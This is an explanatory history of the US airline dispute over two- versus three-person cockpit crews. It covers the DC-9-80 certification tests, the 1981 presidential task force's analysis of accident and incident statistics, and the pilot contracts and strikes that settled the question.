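ALPA's members disagreed about which planes the policy covered. In 1974 Douglas was preparing the DC-9-50, which was 29 feet longer than the original DC-9 and could carry one and a half times as many passengers. In May ALPA's executive board ruled that the plane was too different from the original to count as a stretched version, so it needed three pilots. In November the union's board of directors, led by pilots who flew the DC-9, reversed the ruling. But the directors also ended the exemption for future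 planes by deciding that any jet certificated after January 1, 1975, stretched or not, would need three pilots.

The DC-9 pilots' revolt fits a pattern the task force noticed in its interviews. Pilots who flew in crews of two tended to think two were as safe as three, which pilots in crews of three tended to doubt. These views may reflect experience as much as habit, since each group knew its own cockpit best. Still, a panel of airline pilots could give a different answer depending on who sat on it.

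### The DC-9-80 and the mini-airline

Douglas applied for approval of the DC-9-80, a further stretched version, in August 1977. The FAA's western regional director, Robert Stanton, wrote in February 1978 that the parties had "self-serving economic interests" in the decision. Komons cites an estimate that a third pilot could cost an airline $200,000 a year per aircraft.

Because the DC-9-80 was a derivative, Douglas sought to amend the DC-9's 1965 certificate. Douglas could have relied on the February 1963 rules, which predated Appendix D, but it agreed with the FAA to use the 1977 standards, with some exceptions that did not concern the crew. The FAA judged that ten design changes would reduce workload compared with the DC-9-50. Flight testing lasted more than 1,000 hours, and the FAA took part in about 40% of them.

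The most realistic part was the "mini-airline", in which test crews flew the aircraft as if it were in scheduled service. They made 55 flights over nine consecutive days, mostly short ones in the crowded airspace of the eastern United States. Three two-person crews, each with one pilot from the FAA and one from Douglas, flew for three consecutive days each, by day and night and in whatever weather they met. The planners scheduled longer hours and more landings than most airlines did, close to the legal limits, so that fatigue would have some effect. They added late changes of approach, equipment failures and simulated emergencies, including the incapacitation of a pilot. Cameras and microphones recorded the cockpit, observers took notes, and the pilots filled in rating forms. The evaluation team agreed unanimously that two people could fly the aircraft safely.

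This test was much more thorough than the FAA's six-day crew evaluation of the DC-9-50. It also let tired pilots report feeling overloaded, which a time-line analysis could not reveal. But all six pilots worked for either the manufacturer or the agency that was approving the aircraft, and the test had no three-person crew for comparison. ALPA pointed out that the pilots' daily logs recorded numerous errors even though the workload never became high, and asked how many more the pilots would have made under pressure. That was a fair question, but without a count from a three-person crew, the errors did not show that a third pilot would have prevented them.

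The FAA certificated the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980.

### ALPA's objections and the replies

ALPA complained that the FAA had not used line pilots, who fly an airline's ordinary schedule, alongside the test pilots. Supporters of two-person crews doubted that line pilots would add much to certification flights, and manufacturers already invited their customers' pilots onto some test flights informally. ALPA's argument was stronger, because test pilots are unusually skilled and know the aircraft well, so they may find a job manageable that an average crew would not. Line pilots who belonged to ALPA would have had a stake in the result, but so did the test pilots' employers. The task force recommended that the FAA consider adding qualified line pilots to its certification teams for limited periods.

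ALPA also objected that the mini-airline had left out worst-case scenarios, but the FAA and Douglas had included many of the conditions ALPA suggested. McLucas and colleagues found that the flight tests met most of ALPA's requirements. Many pilots were more worried about broken equipment. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order if those items are on an approved minimum equipment list. If the broken item is the automation that justified removing the third crew member, the two pilots have to do the automation's work. The task force was satisfied with how the FAA had handled this for the DC-9-80, but it recommended that manufacturers in future prepare the list, and test combinations of failures, while the FAA was still deciding on crew size.

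The largest disagreement was over full-mission simulation. ALPA wanted crews to fly complete, realistic flights in a simulator, with air traffic control, bad weather and failures. It had given the FAA a set of scenarios before the certificate was issued. ALPA and FEIA later proposed that crews of two and three fly every new type so that evaluators could compare them. The FAA replied that it lacked suitable simulators and any good way to measure workload and error rates in them. Manufacturers argued that an accurate simulator needs data from flight tests, so waiting for one would cause long and expensive delays. They also said a simulator might never adequately test how well pilots look out for other aircraft.

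The task force accepted that this kind of simulation could come only late in the process, but urged manufacturers to use it more. Airbus already planned to have a training simulator ready for the last three months of A310 testing, and to use it for failures too dangerous to try in the air. Airbus's plan suggests the practical obstacles were less serious than the American manufacturers claimed.

However, the task force sided with the manufacturers on comparing crews of two and three. It thought that no practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size on performance from the effects of training, experience, personality and cockpit design. That is probably true, but it also means that no such experiment could show whether a third pilot helps or makes no difference. The outcome therefore depended on the burden of proof, and the law required Douglas to prove only that two pilots were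 sufficient.

In ALPA's last objection, O'Donnell accused the FAA of certificating aircraft "behind closed doors" and making "back room deals" with manufacturers, and asked it to open the process to the public and ALPA. The National Academies describe certification as a series of tests by the applicant and reviews by an FAA project team, with a board meeting perhaps four to six times, at the main decision points. At the first meeting, the FAA's team and the applicant's agreed on the standards and how to demonstrate compliance. O'Donnell was therefore right about who took part, but this is not evidence of improper deals.

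Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, said the request had "the appeal of a Lorelei and the substance of smoke". He argued that opening the process would give manufacturers' confidential designs to their competitors at home and abroad, and that the FAA could investigate impartially without help. Confidentiality was a good reason to withhold engineering drawings, but a weaker one for excluding outsiders from decisions about which tests to run. The FAA later partly relented and planned to publish the certification basis for each new aircraft, beginning with the Boeing 757 and 767, so that interested parties could comment. Walter Luffsey, the agency's head of aviation standards, told the FAA's *Third Human Factors Workshop on Aviation* (1981) that open planning of research on human error was "a real move in that direction".

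### The best available methods

The task force decided that the FAA had certified the DC-9-80 properly, using the best workload methods then available. It agreed that some of ALPA's criticisms were valid and that Douglas could have added other measures, which might have answered some of ALPA's questions but probably would not have changed the outcome.

It criticized the alternative that ALPA submitted more strongly. Using operating manuals and checklists, the union had counted the crew's duties on the DC-9-80 and on three aircraft with three-person crews, and found a significantly higher workload on the DC-9-80. Many of those duties came before takeoff or after landing, when a short delay does no harm. The count also ignored the complexity of each task and how quickly one followed another. ALPA had made much the same mistake when it counted cockpit instruments in the 1940s.

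But other experts shared ALPA's doubts about the existing methods. The National Research Council's *Aircrew-Vehicle System Interaction* (1982), a review of NASA's research, concluded that nobody had a validated method for predicting how automation would affect human performance, and warned that more automation might therefore bring new risks. The committee included Gabriel of Douglas and a Boeing manager responsible for the 757 and 767 flight decks. Their employers wanted approval for two-pilot aircraft, which makes the conclusion somewhat more credible. *The Measurement of Pilot Workload* (Stein and Rosenberg, 1983), a study for the FAA, likewise noted that many traditional techniques had not succeeded and that the most popular was still to question pilots after a flight.

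McLucas and colleagues thought that pilots' judgment might well be the best measure available. They recommended combining time-line analysis with better-designed pilot ratings, and adding FAA staff who understood digital cockpits and software. They also found that the FAA's flight-test guide was missing its chapter on minimum crew. Sixteen years after the rule took effect, evaluators still relied on Appendix D and past practice.

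The FAA finally issued guidance, *Minimum Flightcrew*, in February 1993. It adopts much of what ALPA had asked for, including tests with combinations of inoperative equipment, and "highly" recommends that line pilots do some of the evaluation, but none of this is mandatory. The guidance accepts time-line analysis but cautions that no absolute standard exists for interpreting the results, and that comparison with an older cockpit is less useful when a new design greatly changes the pilots' duties. The certification team makes the final decision by consensus. The manufacturer's design still usually determines the crew size at the outset, and the tests check whether that crew is large enough.

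### The threatened stoppage

After the DC-9-80 decision, ALPA members demonstrated outside the White House. Early in 1981 the union threatened a one-day nationwide stoppage on March 2, saying it wanted to alert the public and the new Reagan administration to a "mismanaged" FAA.

The new transportation secretary, Drew Lewis, met O'Donnell and announced on February 20 that the president would appoint a task force to review the DC-9-80 certificate and consider whether two people could safely fly the next generation of jets. In return, Lewis said, ALPA had promised to abide by the findings. In his memorandum of March 5, Reagan did not mention the threatened stoppage. He explained that the FAA would ordinarily handle such questions but then had neither an administrator nor a deputy.

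O'Donnell had given his promise about two weeks before Reagan appointed the panel, which had 120 days to report. Its chairman, John McLucas, was a satellite company executive who had previously led the FAA, the agency he would now be judging. He served with Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research center, and Howard Leaf, the inspector general of the Air Force.

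## What the safety evidence showed in 1981

By 1980, jets with two-person crews made up about 24% of the scheduled American fleet and flew 42% of its passenger departures. Boeing, the FAA and the unions had already studied the safety record of these aircraft and reached different conclusions.

McLucas and colleagues gave the accident evidence to a panel of five military officers and a researcher from Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. The panel had trouble assembling the data because no single federal agency collected and checked it, and the existing databases were incomplete and inconsistent with one another.

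The task force rejected the claims that supporters of three-person crews cared only about jobs and that supporters of two-person crews cared only about profit. It reasoned that pilots would suffer if needless costs ruined their airlines, and that accidents would hurt manufacturers and airlines, whose executives and their families were passengers too. This reasoning holds only for large effects. An airline could usually survive the cost of an unnecessary third pilot, and a manufacturer might never lose a sale because a two-person crew was slightly more dangerous. FAA World (1981) quotes Homer Mouden of the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, who believed that ALPA really saw crew size as a safety issue but was also influenced by the wish to keep jobs.

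### Which accidents to leave out

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, counts an event as an accident if operating the aircraft kills or seriously injures someone or causes substantial damage. Many accidents, such as a passenger breaking an ankle in turbulence, have nothing to do with the number of pilots. Analysts therefore removed the accidents they considered irrelevant before comparing crews of different sizes, a step they called normalizing the data. This was sensible, but it required them to judge each accident, and they usually knew which answer their employer or union preferred.

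The FAA's 1978 study covered five types of jet from 1967 to 1976, and an April 1981 update added three more years. After excluding accidents that it thought could not have involved the crew in flight, the FAA found that two-person crews had a significantly lower accident rate per departure, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. It concluded only that airlines were flying aircraft with two-person crews "in as safe a manner" as those with three. The task force reapplied the FAA's criteria, found that the agency had used them inconsistently, and removed 50 accidents that the FAA had kept. Two-person crews then had a slightly higher accident rate than three-person crews, but the difference was not significant.

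Boeing's *The Jet Transport Safety Record* (1981) used worldwide data and reported that two-person crews had significantly lower accident rates per departure from 1968 to 1980. It reported this for all accidents, for those that destroyed the aircraft and for fatal ones, and also when it counted only accidents that Boeing classed as crew-caused. Time presented Boeing's statistics to general readers in *Will two in the cockpit do?*

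In July 1980, R. K. Hinz Jr. of Western Airlines, which still flew the 737 with three-person crews, wrote a rebuttal of Boeing's preliminary results. He objected that Boeing had not followed the causes and contributing factors the NTSB recorded when deciding which accidents to attribute to the crew. Using the NTSB's factors, Hinz found lower accident rates for three-person crews than for two-person crews, and for the three-person Boeing 727 than for the two-person DC-9.

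The task force had no serious complaint about the accuracy, completeness or objectivity of Boeing's data, but it rejected the conclusion. Even when a crew had made a mistake, the task force usually could not see how crew size had mattered. Often only the pilot at the controls had time to act, or the captain already had all the information a colleague could reasonably have supplied. This criticism also limits what the unions could conclude from the same records. If a third pilot could have affected only a few of the accidents labeled crew-related, the rest would hide much of any benefit.

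ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had higher accident rates for reasons that might have little to do with their crews. The task force thought this objection might have some validity. But ALPA made a similar mistake by adding several older turboprops to the two-person group, which allowed it to report a better record for three-person crews on short and medium routes. According to ALPA's own data, those turboprops had a significantly higher rate of crew-related accidents than two-person jets.

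FEIA relied partly on an unpublished paper by C. M. Schonberger (1980), which dismissed accident statistics as inconclusive and examined rule violations and near misses instead. Schonberger reported that DC-9 crews accounted for 60% of the near mid-air collisions involving two-person crews. The task force confirmed the figure but noted that he had not adjusted it for how much each type of aircraft flew. The DC-9 flew so often that its near-collision rate was lower than that of most other types. ALPA and Europilote, a European pilots' group, were more careful in a joint 1980 paper. They thought the accident figures favored three-person crews but advised caution in using such figures to compare aircraft.

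ALPA and FEIA also argued that the automation replacing the third crew member would break down too often. They cited a count of equipment problems reported to the FAA from 1974 to 1978, which showed higher failure rates on newer aircraft types. Douglas replied that the newest types were all wide-bodies, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of technology from those of size. An engineers' union, the Seattle Professional Engineering Employees Association, also opposed the pilots, arguing that failures should be counted per flight hour. By that measure, it said, mature systems on newer aircraft did no worse than those on the first jets.

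The task force also found that differences in age complicated comparisons between engines. In 1976 the engine of one of the newer wide-bodies shut down in flight at twice the rate of an older engine, but it was in its third full year of service and the older engine had been flying for 13 years. When the task force compared the two engines at the same age, the newer one had the lower shutdown rate in all but one of its first eight years. The task force found no reason to expect the new systems to be less reliable, but it could not confirm the manufacturers' predictions.

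The studies by Boeing, the FAA and the unions each supported the position that its sponsor already held. Serious accidents were so rare that including or excluding a few dozen, or moving one family of aircraft to another group, could reverse the result without any invented data.

### Seventy-four crew-related accidents

The panel then built its own database, starting from NTSB records that nobody had yet normalized. It included 230 accidents to scheduled American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. In 74 of them, the NTSB had named a pilot or flight engineer as a probable cause or a factor. The panel took most of its figures for departures and flying hours from the Civil Aeronautics Board and filled the gaps with data from six airlines. McLucas and colleagues published these rates:

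| | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The biggest gap, in the first row, was the only difference the task force found statistically significant. It is weak evidence about crew size because most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were mainly injuries in turbulence. The 747 had a crew of three, but it also carried several hundred people on long flights, so more people spent more time at risk of a fall.

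Crew-related accidents are more relevant. Two-person crews had a lower rate of these accidents per departure than three-person crews but a higher rate per hour, because their flights were shorter. The published rates imply that an average flight lasted about 0.9 hours with a two-person crew and 1.8 hours with a three-person crew.

If both kinds of crew had 1.5 crew-related accidents per million departures, the rates per million flight hours would be about 1.7 for two-person crews and 0.8 for three-person crews, which is close to what the table shows. Two-person crews would look twice as dangerous because they took off and landed twice as often per hour of flying.

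The task force preferred to measure accidents per departure rather than per hour because most accidents happen near airports. That was the right choice for this comparison, since crew-related accidents happened mostly during takeoff and landing, and every flight has one of each. A rate per hour would be better for a danger that grows with time in the air, such as a pilot falling ill.

The task force did not publish a margin of error, but its figures are detailed enough to calculate one. The rates and totals together imply about 15.8 million departures with two-person crews and 29.4 million with three, and so about 23 and 51 crew-related accidents. The rate for two-person crews was 1.46 ÷ 1.73, or 0.84 times the rate for three. If accidents occur independently and at random, the 95% interval for that ratio is approximately:

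exp[ln 0.84 ± 1.96 × √(1/23 + 1/51)] = 0.52 to 1.38

The data are therefore compatible with two-person crews having anywhere from about half as many crew-related accidents per departure as three-person crews to nearly 40% more. Two-person crews flew roughly 1.7 million passenger departures in 1980. Over that many departures, the range is equivalent to between about 1.4 fewer and about 1.1 more crew-related accidents than three-person crews would have had.

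A study can find no difference even when one exists. If two-person crews had raised the crew-related accident rate by half, ten years of American records would have had only about an even chance of showing the increase at the usual level of statistical significance.

By the same method, the ratio per hour is 1.65, with an interval of about 1.0 to 2.7. This result favors three-person crews and is borderline statistically significant. Anyone who measured accidents per hour could have nearly proved the unions' case with the same 74 accidents.

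Pooling ten years of data may also have made two-person crews look slightly safer. Accident rates fell sharply during the 1970s while two-person crews flew a growing share of departures, so more of their flying was in the later, safer years. They flew about 35% of departures over the decade but 42% in 1980.

The 737 offered a fairer test, because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three. The task force compared the two and found no significant difference. But in the late 1970s, three-person 737s made only about 10% of the departures by two-engine jets. With that share and an average accident rate, they would have had two or three crew-related accidents in a decade. Their share was probably higher in the early 1970s, but the sample would still have been tiny.

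The panel also read the NTSB's files on the 74 accidents to learn whether another crew member would have helped. The files described in detail what had happened but not why, and the investigators had not considered crew size in any of the cases, even indirectly.

Komons thought the raw figures slightly favored two-pilot crews but that accidents were too rare to support a firm conclusion for either side. Flight Safety Digest (1990) later warned similarly about crew training that a single accident can greatly change accident rates and that a fall in accidents at one airline does not prove its training works.

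### Violations and voluntary reports

Smaller mistakes happen much more often than accidents, so counting them can reveal a difference that accident counts would miss. But such a count includes only the mistakes that someone noticed and recorded.

The FAA's enforcement records for 1975 to 1979 contained 189 crew-related airline violations. Two-person crews committed 67 and three-person crews 109, and the records did not identify the aircraft in the other 13. FEIA had reported that DC-9 crews broke air traffic control rules at about twice the rate of 727 crews. The task force counted only cases in which the FAA had taken final action. It found that two-person crews disobeyed controllers at a slightly higher rate than three-person crews, and DC-9 crews at a slightly higher rate than 727 crews, but neither difference was significant.

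ALPA's best statistical evidence came from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers voluntarily report hazards, including ones they may have caused themselves. Using reports from May 1978 to June 1980, ALPA found that two-person crews more often strayed from their assigned altitude or had other problems with their clearances. It also cited reports suggesting that distractions affected these crews more.

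The task force checked both claims. The reports did not record crew size, so the task force's analysts inferred it from the narratives. Of 282 altitude deviations, 149 involved two-engine aircraft, and the analysts could establish crew size in 86 of those. They divided the other 63 according to the share of departures flown by each size of crew. The result agreed with ALPA's and indicated that two-person crews very probably had a significantly higher rate of reported deviations. The reports on distraction also suggested a higher rate for two-person crews.

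McLucas and colleagues nevertheless declined to rely on this evidence, with good reason. Nobody had verified the reports, and crews chose whether to file them. The dispute over crew size was also at its height, which could have given some two-person crews an extra incentive to report difficulties.

The task force's argument that the difference did not appear in the accident or violation rates is less persuasive. A fairly large effect could have gone undetected in the accident data, and the rate of disobeying controllers was, if anything, slightly higher for two-person crews. A third person plausibly caught some altitude errors, but how many accidents that would have prevented is unknown, because most deviations end with just a correction.

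Two-person crews had fewer reported near mid-air collisions per departure than three-person crews. From 1975 to 1980 the FAA recorded 151 involving two-person crews, or 15.09 per million departures, and 469 involving three-person crews, or 25.17 per million. The difference was significant, although the rates per hour were almost equal. The task force described the three-person rate per departure as "about twice" the two-person rate, when it was about 1.7 times as high.

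Pilots reported these incidents voluntarily too, and decided for themselves what was close enough to count. The higher rate might mean that three-person crews had more close calls, but it might equally mean that the third person spotted aircraft that a crew of two would have missed, which would support ALPA's position.

### A third pair of eyes

In good weather, pilots must watch for and avoid other aircraft, even under air traffic control. ALPA and FEIA argued that a third crew member made this lookout more effective, especially near busy airports, and had often prevented collisions.

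Their main experimental evidence was a study that United Air Lines and ALPA published together in March 1969, based on observations by 737 pilots. The third crew member spotted significantly more traffic, and more missed procedures, than either of the other two. After an extended evaluation involving United, federal arbitrators later concluded that a two-person crew should eventually be possible on the 737, but that a third member would add to safety while the aircraft was new.

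The task force dismissed the traffic results as "neither surprising nor significant" because everyone in the cockpit had a vested interest in the outcome. The pilots' interest was clear before the study began. ALPA's three-pilot policy was already in force, and *Pilots May Want Three In Boeings*, a New Zealand newspaper report from November 1967, mentions suggestions that American pilots would refuse to fly the 737 without a third person.

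This criticism applied to the study's measurements as well as the pilots' motives, because the results depended on how hard the pilots searched the sky. A third pilot who knew the study's purpose could search harder than usual, and the other two could search less hard. Such a study needs some way to check the pilots' effort.

The study also made the wrong comparison for settling the dispute, which depended on how much dangerous traffic the other two pilots would both have missed. On the 737 the third pilot sat in the jump seat and had no essential duties, according to FAA World, since an FAA inspector could take the seat at any time without notice. Someone with so little else to do would be expected to see more traffic than a pilot who is flying.

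Even so, the task force was too quick to call the result insignificant. United, which shared responsibility for the study, stood to save money by flying with two people in the cockpit. And the task force accepted the favorable verdict of the DC-9-80's test crews, whose employers had a stake too. It set the result aside because of the pilots' stake, when it could have asked for a repeat of the 1969 study with better controls.

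The task force's own analysis of the NASA reports found some evidence that the third crew member helped spot other aircraft. In near misses where a three-person crew had seen the other aircraft in time to take evasive action, the third person had seen it first 37% of the time, slightly more than the one-third expected if all three were equally good lookouts. This counts against the manufacturers' claim that the third crew member could hardly see out. The task force also noticed that the drawings behind this claim assumed a person who never moved their head. But the reports could not show how often one of the other two would have seen the traffic a moment later.

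There were too few actual collisions to show whether crew size affected the risk. Airline jets were in 12 mid-air collisions between 1967 and 1979, six involving the DC-9, which had a two-person crew, and six involving the 707 and 727, which had three-person crews. The DC-9 had 0.44 collisions per million departures and the other two types together had 0.24, so two-person crews appeared to do much worse.

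The task force then excluded collisions that the NTSB considered unavoidable. It also excluded a DC-9 collision because a fully qualified captain had been riding in the jump seat, so the cockpit did not really have a crew of two. The rates became 0.22 and 0.21. Both exclusions are defensible, but together they erased a nearly twofold difference, and each final rate was based on five collisions or fewer. The DC-9 collision also shows that a third qualified person in the cockpit does not always prevent an accident.

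The unions' position was inconsistent in places. They wanted a flight engineer's panel facing the side of the cockpit, which would turn the third crew member away from the best view and could block a side window. They also said the airspace was too "hostile" for two-person crews, but they had not raised this objection with the task force about new commuter aircraft that would fly in it.

The task force found that the air traffic system was demanding but improving. Controller errors involving airline jets had stayed roughly constant since 1975 while traffic grew. According to FAA data, the average time between failures of the main radar and computer systems had almost doubled between 1977 and 1980. The FAA had a stake in those numbers, and a 1981 congressional report criticized how it recorded outages.

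The task force preferred to prevent collisions electronically. On June 23, 1981, nine days before the task force reported, the FAA selected a system called TCAS, which would warn pilots of nearby aircraft and, in its advanced form, tell them to climb or descend. TCAS addressed the risk of collision more directly than another lookout could. But the FAA expected the first units to take three years to reach production and the advanced ones four, so TCAS could not yet help the crews already flying DC-9-80s.

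### A sick pilot and a crowded cockpit

ALPA and FEIA also wanted a third person as a backup in case one pilot collapsed. In a crew of two, the other pilot has to fly the aircraft, talk to air traffic control and perhaps pull an unconscious colleague away from the controls.

The manufacturers and airlines answered that if the flight engineer in a three-person crew collapsed, a pilot might have to leave the controls to restrain the engineer and set the switches on the engineer's panel. Once back in the pilot's seat, that pilot could no longer reach the panel. In a cockpit designed for two, one person could reach everything.

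McLucas and colleagues found 59 cases of incapacitation on American airlines between 1971 and 1980, 49 in three-person crews and 10 in two-person crews. The rate for three-person crews was 1.3 times as high per hour as for two-person crews, and 2.4 times as high per departure. The hourly rate is the better measure because illness can strike at any point in a flight. Three-person crews have 1.5 times as many people, so they should have about 1.5 times as many cases per hour, which is close to the observed 1.3.

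ALPA's argument concerned what happens after a pilot collapses, which these rates do not measure. The task force reported that no known incapacitation had led to a fatal accident on an American scheduled airline. It cited cases, with crews of two and of three, in which the remaining pilot had successfully taken over at a critical moment of the approach. It concluded that in domestic flying the risk was no greater with a crew of two.

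Ten cases without a fatal accident are only slightly reassuring, because a run like that would still happen about 6% of the time if as many as one in four incapacitations in a two-person crew ended in a fatal accident. The precautions matter more than the number of cases. Pilots on the same flight ate different meals, and many airlines, but not all, trained pilots to take over if a colleague failed to respond properly to two spoken messages. The task force recommended that the FAA require this training.

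The unions also argued that a third person would notice errors and shield the pilots from interruptions. Manufacturers and airlines cited research in which small groups solved problems better than large ones, and said that a third person with too little to do would get bored and distract the others.

The task force reviewed the psychological research and found no compelling reason to prefer any size of team. Most of the experiments had taken place in laboratories and did not resemble a cockpit, where one person commands the others. The task force called the research equivocal but still concluded that larger crews were harder to integrate, which went further than the evidence did.

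An NTSB study of 17 approach and landing accidents seemed to weaken the case for a third crew member. Twelve of the accidents involved three-person crews, and the third person had warned the pilot about a departure from the proper flight path in only 2 of those 12. But the study included only accidents, so it left out any flight that a third person's warning had saved. ALPA made the same point in a 2024 white paper on its website Cleared to Dream, arguing that pilots' successful interventions go underreported because nothing bad follows. The argument is correct, but it applies as much to a second pilot as to a third crew member, and it cannot show how many rescues went uncounted. The unions supplied reports in which a third crew member had apparently prevented an accident, and the task force found others in which the third person seemed to have contributed to one.

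### From "no difference shown" to "at least as safe"

The task force concluded that aircraft with two-person and three-person crews had "statistically indistinguishable safety records". It noted that two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures over more than 14 years. It therefore judged aircraft flown by two people to be "at least as safe" as those flown by three.

The second statement does not follow from the first. Failing to find a difference would justify "at least as safe" only if the data could rule out a difference that mattered, and they could not rule out a crew-related accident rate nearly 40% higher. By the same method of calculation, if the two kinds of crew were in fact equally safe, ruling out a 25% increase would take data on about 340 crew-related accidents. At the 1970s rate, American airlines would have needed more than 45 years to have that many.

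The same objection applies to ALPA, which could not show that three-person crews were safer. The best single estimate from the accident records, the rate of crew-related accidents per departure, was slightly lower for two-person crews. A fair summary would have been that the two crew sizes were about equally safe, as far as anyone could tell. The records also strongly support the simpler claim that flying with two pilots was safe by the standards of the time. Two-person crews had one crew-related accident for roughly every 685,000 departures, and in 1980 certificated American airlines flew more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident.

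The comparison also did not test ALPA's claim that a third pilot would make the same aircraft safer. It compared the accident records of different aircraft, each flown by the crew it was designed for, such as the two-person DC-9 and the three-person 727. A well-designed two-person jet could match the record of an older three-person jet and still benefit from another pilot. The Allied Pilots Association, which represented American's pilots and took a position between the two camps, told the task force that this was the right comparison to make. The task force relied largely on its judgment of the cockpit, the test flights and the limited view from the third seat when it wrote that a third crew member in the DC-9-80 "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

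It applied the same wording to the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, though it said only that two people could "potentially" fly them safely, because none of these aircraft had yet passed their tests. It saw no need for a larger crew on larger aircraft, even on long-range flights, as long as airlines supplied relief crews for particularly long ones, such as those over eight hours. It had less evidence for this conclusion, because the two-person flights in its accident data had lasted less than an hour on average and it had limited its finding on incapacitation to domestic flying. By the end of the decade, two-person crews were crossing oceans. In *Fatigue Factor On Two-Man Crew*, the airline pilots Davenport and Jensen (1989) urged manufacturers and airlines to do more about the fatigue that came with this change.

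## How airlines and pilots settled the third seat

When the task force reported in July 1981, United and Western were the only American airlines still flying the Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit. The others had dropped the third pilot through arbitration, bargaining or, in one case, a long strike.

Delta's pilots had never asked for a third pilot on the DC-9. *Flying the Line Volume II* (Hopkins, 2000), a second history that ALPA published, says they agreed to a crew of two in April 1964, a year before the FAA approved one. After the first year of service, the captain who had led their evaluation of the aircraft polled everyone flying it, and only 2 of 75 wanted a third pilot. United's pilots were furious about the agreement, but ALPA's president accepted the poll as decisive. The poll is fair evidence that the workload was manageable, although pilots who had already agreed to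 a crew of two might have been reluctant to call that a mistake.

### The arbitrators and the 737

In 1970 a federal arbitration panel required three pilots on United's 737s for the length of the next contract. The ruling bound only United, but McLucas and colleagues report that it influenced Western, Wien and Frontier to accept a third pilot too.

A year later, another arbitrator let Aloha Airlines fly the 737 with two pilots because Aloha flew in fair weather and light traffic. The same arbitrator endorsed three pilots for other 737 flights in the United States. In 1973, Wien Air Alaska also asked to fly with two. Its arbitrator compared the earlier cases, decided that Wien's flying was more like United's than Aloha's, and kept the third pilot.

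These were safety arguments, since cockpit workload depends on weather and traffic. But the 737 had been in service for only three to five years, too short for accident rates to be useful evidence. The arbitrators were also settling contract disputes, so their rulings applied only until an airline and its pilots agreed on something else.

### Selling the seat

Piedmont offered its pilots higher pay and shorter hours for flying in two-person crews. Hopkins says they agreed in a secret side letter to their 1967 contract, while FAA historian Nick Komons places the deal after Aloha's ruling. Frontier's pilots accepted a similar offer in 1976. ALPA responded by putting its Frontier branch under trusteeship, which gave the union's national officers control. The pilots kept flying in two-person crews, and ALPA later quietly lifted the trusteeship.

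Such offers were hard to refuse. Komons put the cost of a third pilot at $200,000 a year per aircraft. Each aircraft needs four crews, so removing the seat saves the cost of four pilots and leaves eight. An airline that gave half the saving to those eight could pay each of them $12,500 more a year and still keep $100,000 per aircraft. The losers would be the four most junior pilots, or people the airline had not yet hired, who had no vote on the contract.

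A vote to accept such a deal is therefore ambiguous evidence about safety. The pilots may have thought the third person useless, or they may have seen a small safety benefit and preferred the money. They are unlikely to have accepted if they believed their lives depended on the third person.

### The strike at Wien

In exchange for the third seat, Wien also offered to acquire a small local airline and make the 737's third pilots captains of that airline's Twin Otters, which are small propeller planes. The pilots refused. When the company decided to cut the crew to two, they went on strike on May 8, 1977, and stayed out for more than 21 months.

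Hopkins argues that crew size was only part of the dispute. Wien's new owner had bought the airline with borrowed money and was selling its assets to pay the debt. Management also fired the 737's third pilots on the anniversary of their hiring and rehired them at the bottom of the seniority list, so they never finished their year of probation. Hopkins's account comes mostly from strikers and union officers, and Wien's managers might have explained the practice differently.

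The airline flew a reduced schedule with 12 pilots who crossed the picket line and 69 it hired from outside. The 132 strikers lived on payments from ALPA, which for a third pilot on the 737 came to $1,000 a month, about a third of normal pay.

ALPA had supported the strike at Wien as a test of its crew policy. Democrats in Congress helped end the strike by making a presidential emergency board for Wien a condition of their support for the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which removed federal control of airline routes and fares. President Carter's board put the strikers back to work ahead of their replacements in seniority, but it also found that Wien should fly the 737 with two pilots. According to Hopkins, the board expressly declined to take a side on whether ALPA's policy improved safety.

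### United changes course

While the government controlled fares, airlines could pass higher labor costs on to passengers. After deregulation, a rival that flew the same aircraft with two pilots could charge less than United, which paid to fill a third seat.

United's pilots were still ALPA's strongest supporters of a three-person crew. In October 1980 their delegates walked out of the union's convention for three days over the issue, and ALPA's leaders feared that they would leave for good. But the pilots were also frustrated by slow promotion, and some had spent 15 years as flight engineers. United's chief executive, Richard Ferris, promised that looser work rules would let the airline grow and promote more of them to captain.

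Hopkins reports that negotiators had settled the basic terms of a new contract at United by March 1981, the month Reagan appointed the task force. Pilots would work about two more days a month and receive a series of 6% raises. The pilots asked ALPA's executive board to waive Article XX, the union's three-pilot policy, and the board agreed. On August 13, six weeks after the task force reported, they ratified the contract with 83% in favor. It let United fly the 737 with two pilots, and the coming Boeing 767 with whatever crew the FAA approved. T. P. Austin, an official of United's pilots, said the extra pilot had "put us in a very unfavorable competitive position".

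Within about a year many of them felt cheated, because United's profits had grown faster than its fleet.

### Two new Boeings and an Australian exception

The unions' bargaining power also influenced aircraft design. Eastern, the first customer for the Boeing 757, agreed under union pressure to keep a third cockpit seat, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In 1980 Boeing presented plans for two-person cockpits in both the 757 and the 767, but it still intended to equip the first 767s for three-person crews.

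The FAA approved the 767 for two pilots when the first aircraft were already coming off the assembly line. Boeing then had to convert about 30 of them by removing the flight engineer's station and rearranging the controls (Hamilton 2026, *The 767*). Airlines wanted two-pilot crews to save on labor. They also wanted pilots to be able to fly the 757 and 767 on a single qualification, which cut training costs and made scheduling easier.

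*Flight Engineer*, a post on a pilots' forum and so a weak source, says conversion cost about $2 million per aircraft. An airline saving $200,000 a year would have needed ten years to recover that, before interest. If the figure is right, airlines must have expected the third seat to become more expensive or valued the shared qualification highly.

Only Ansett, an Australian airline, took the 767 with three seats. Flight International reported that it had given in to union pressure, at an estimated cost of A$3.5 million ($2.6 million) a year for five aircraft, or about $520,000 each. Australian Aviation's *The 767 Comes to Australia* noted that a future buyer could easily have the cockpit converted. The forum post attributes the seat's survival to a 1984 promise by Ansett's head that engineers would have work until they were 60. That promise may explain why Ansett kept the seat, but it came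 too late to explain the original order, because the aircraft had entered service in 1983.

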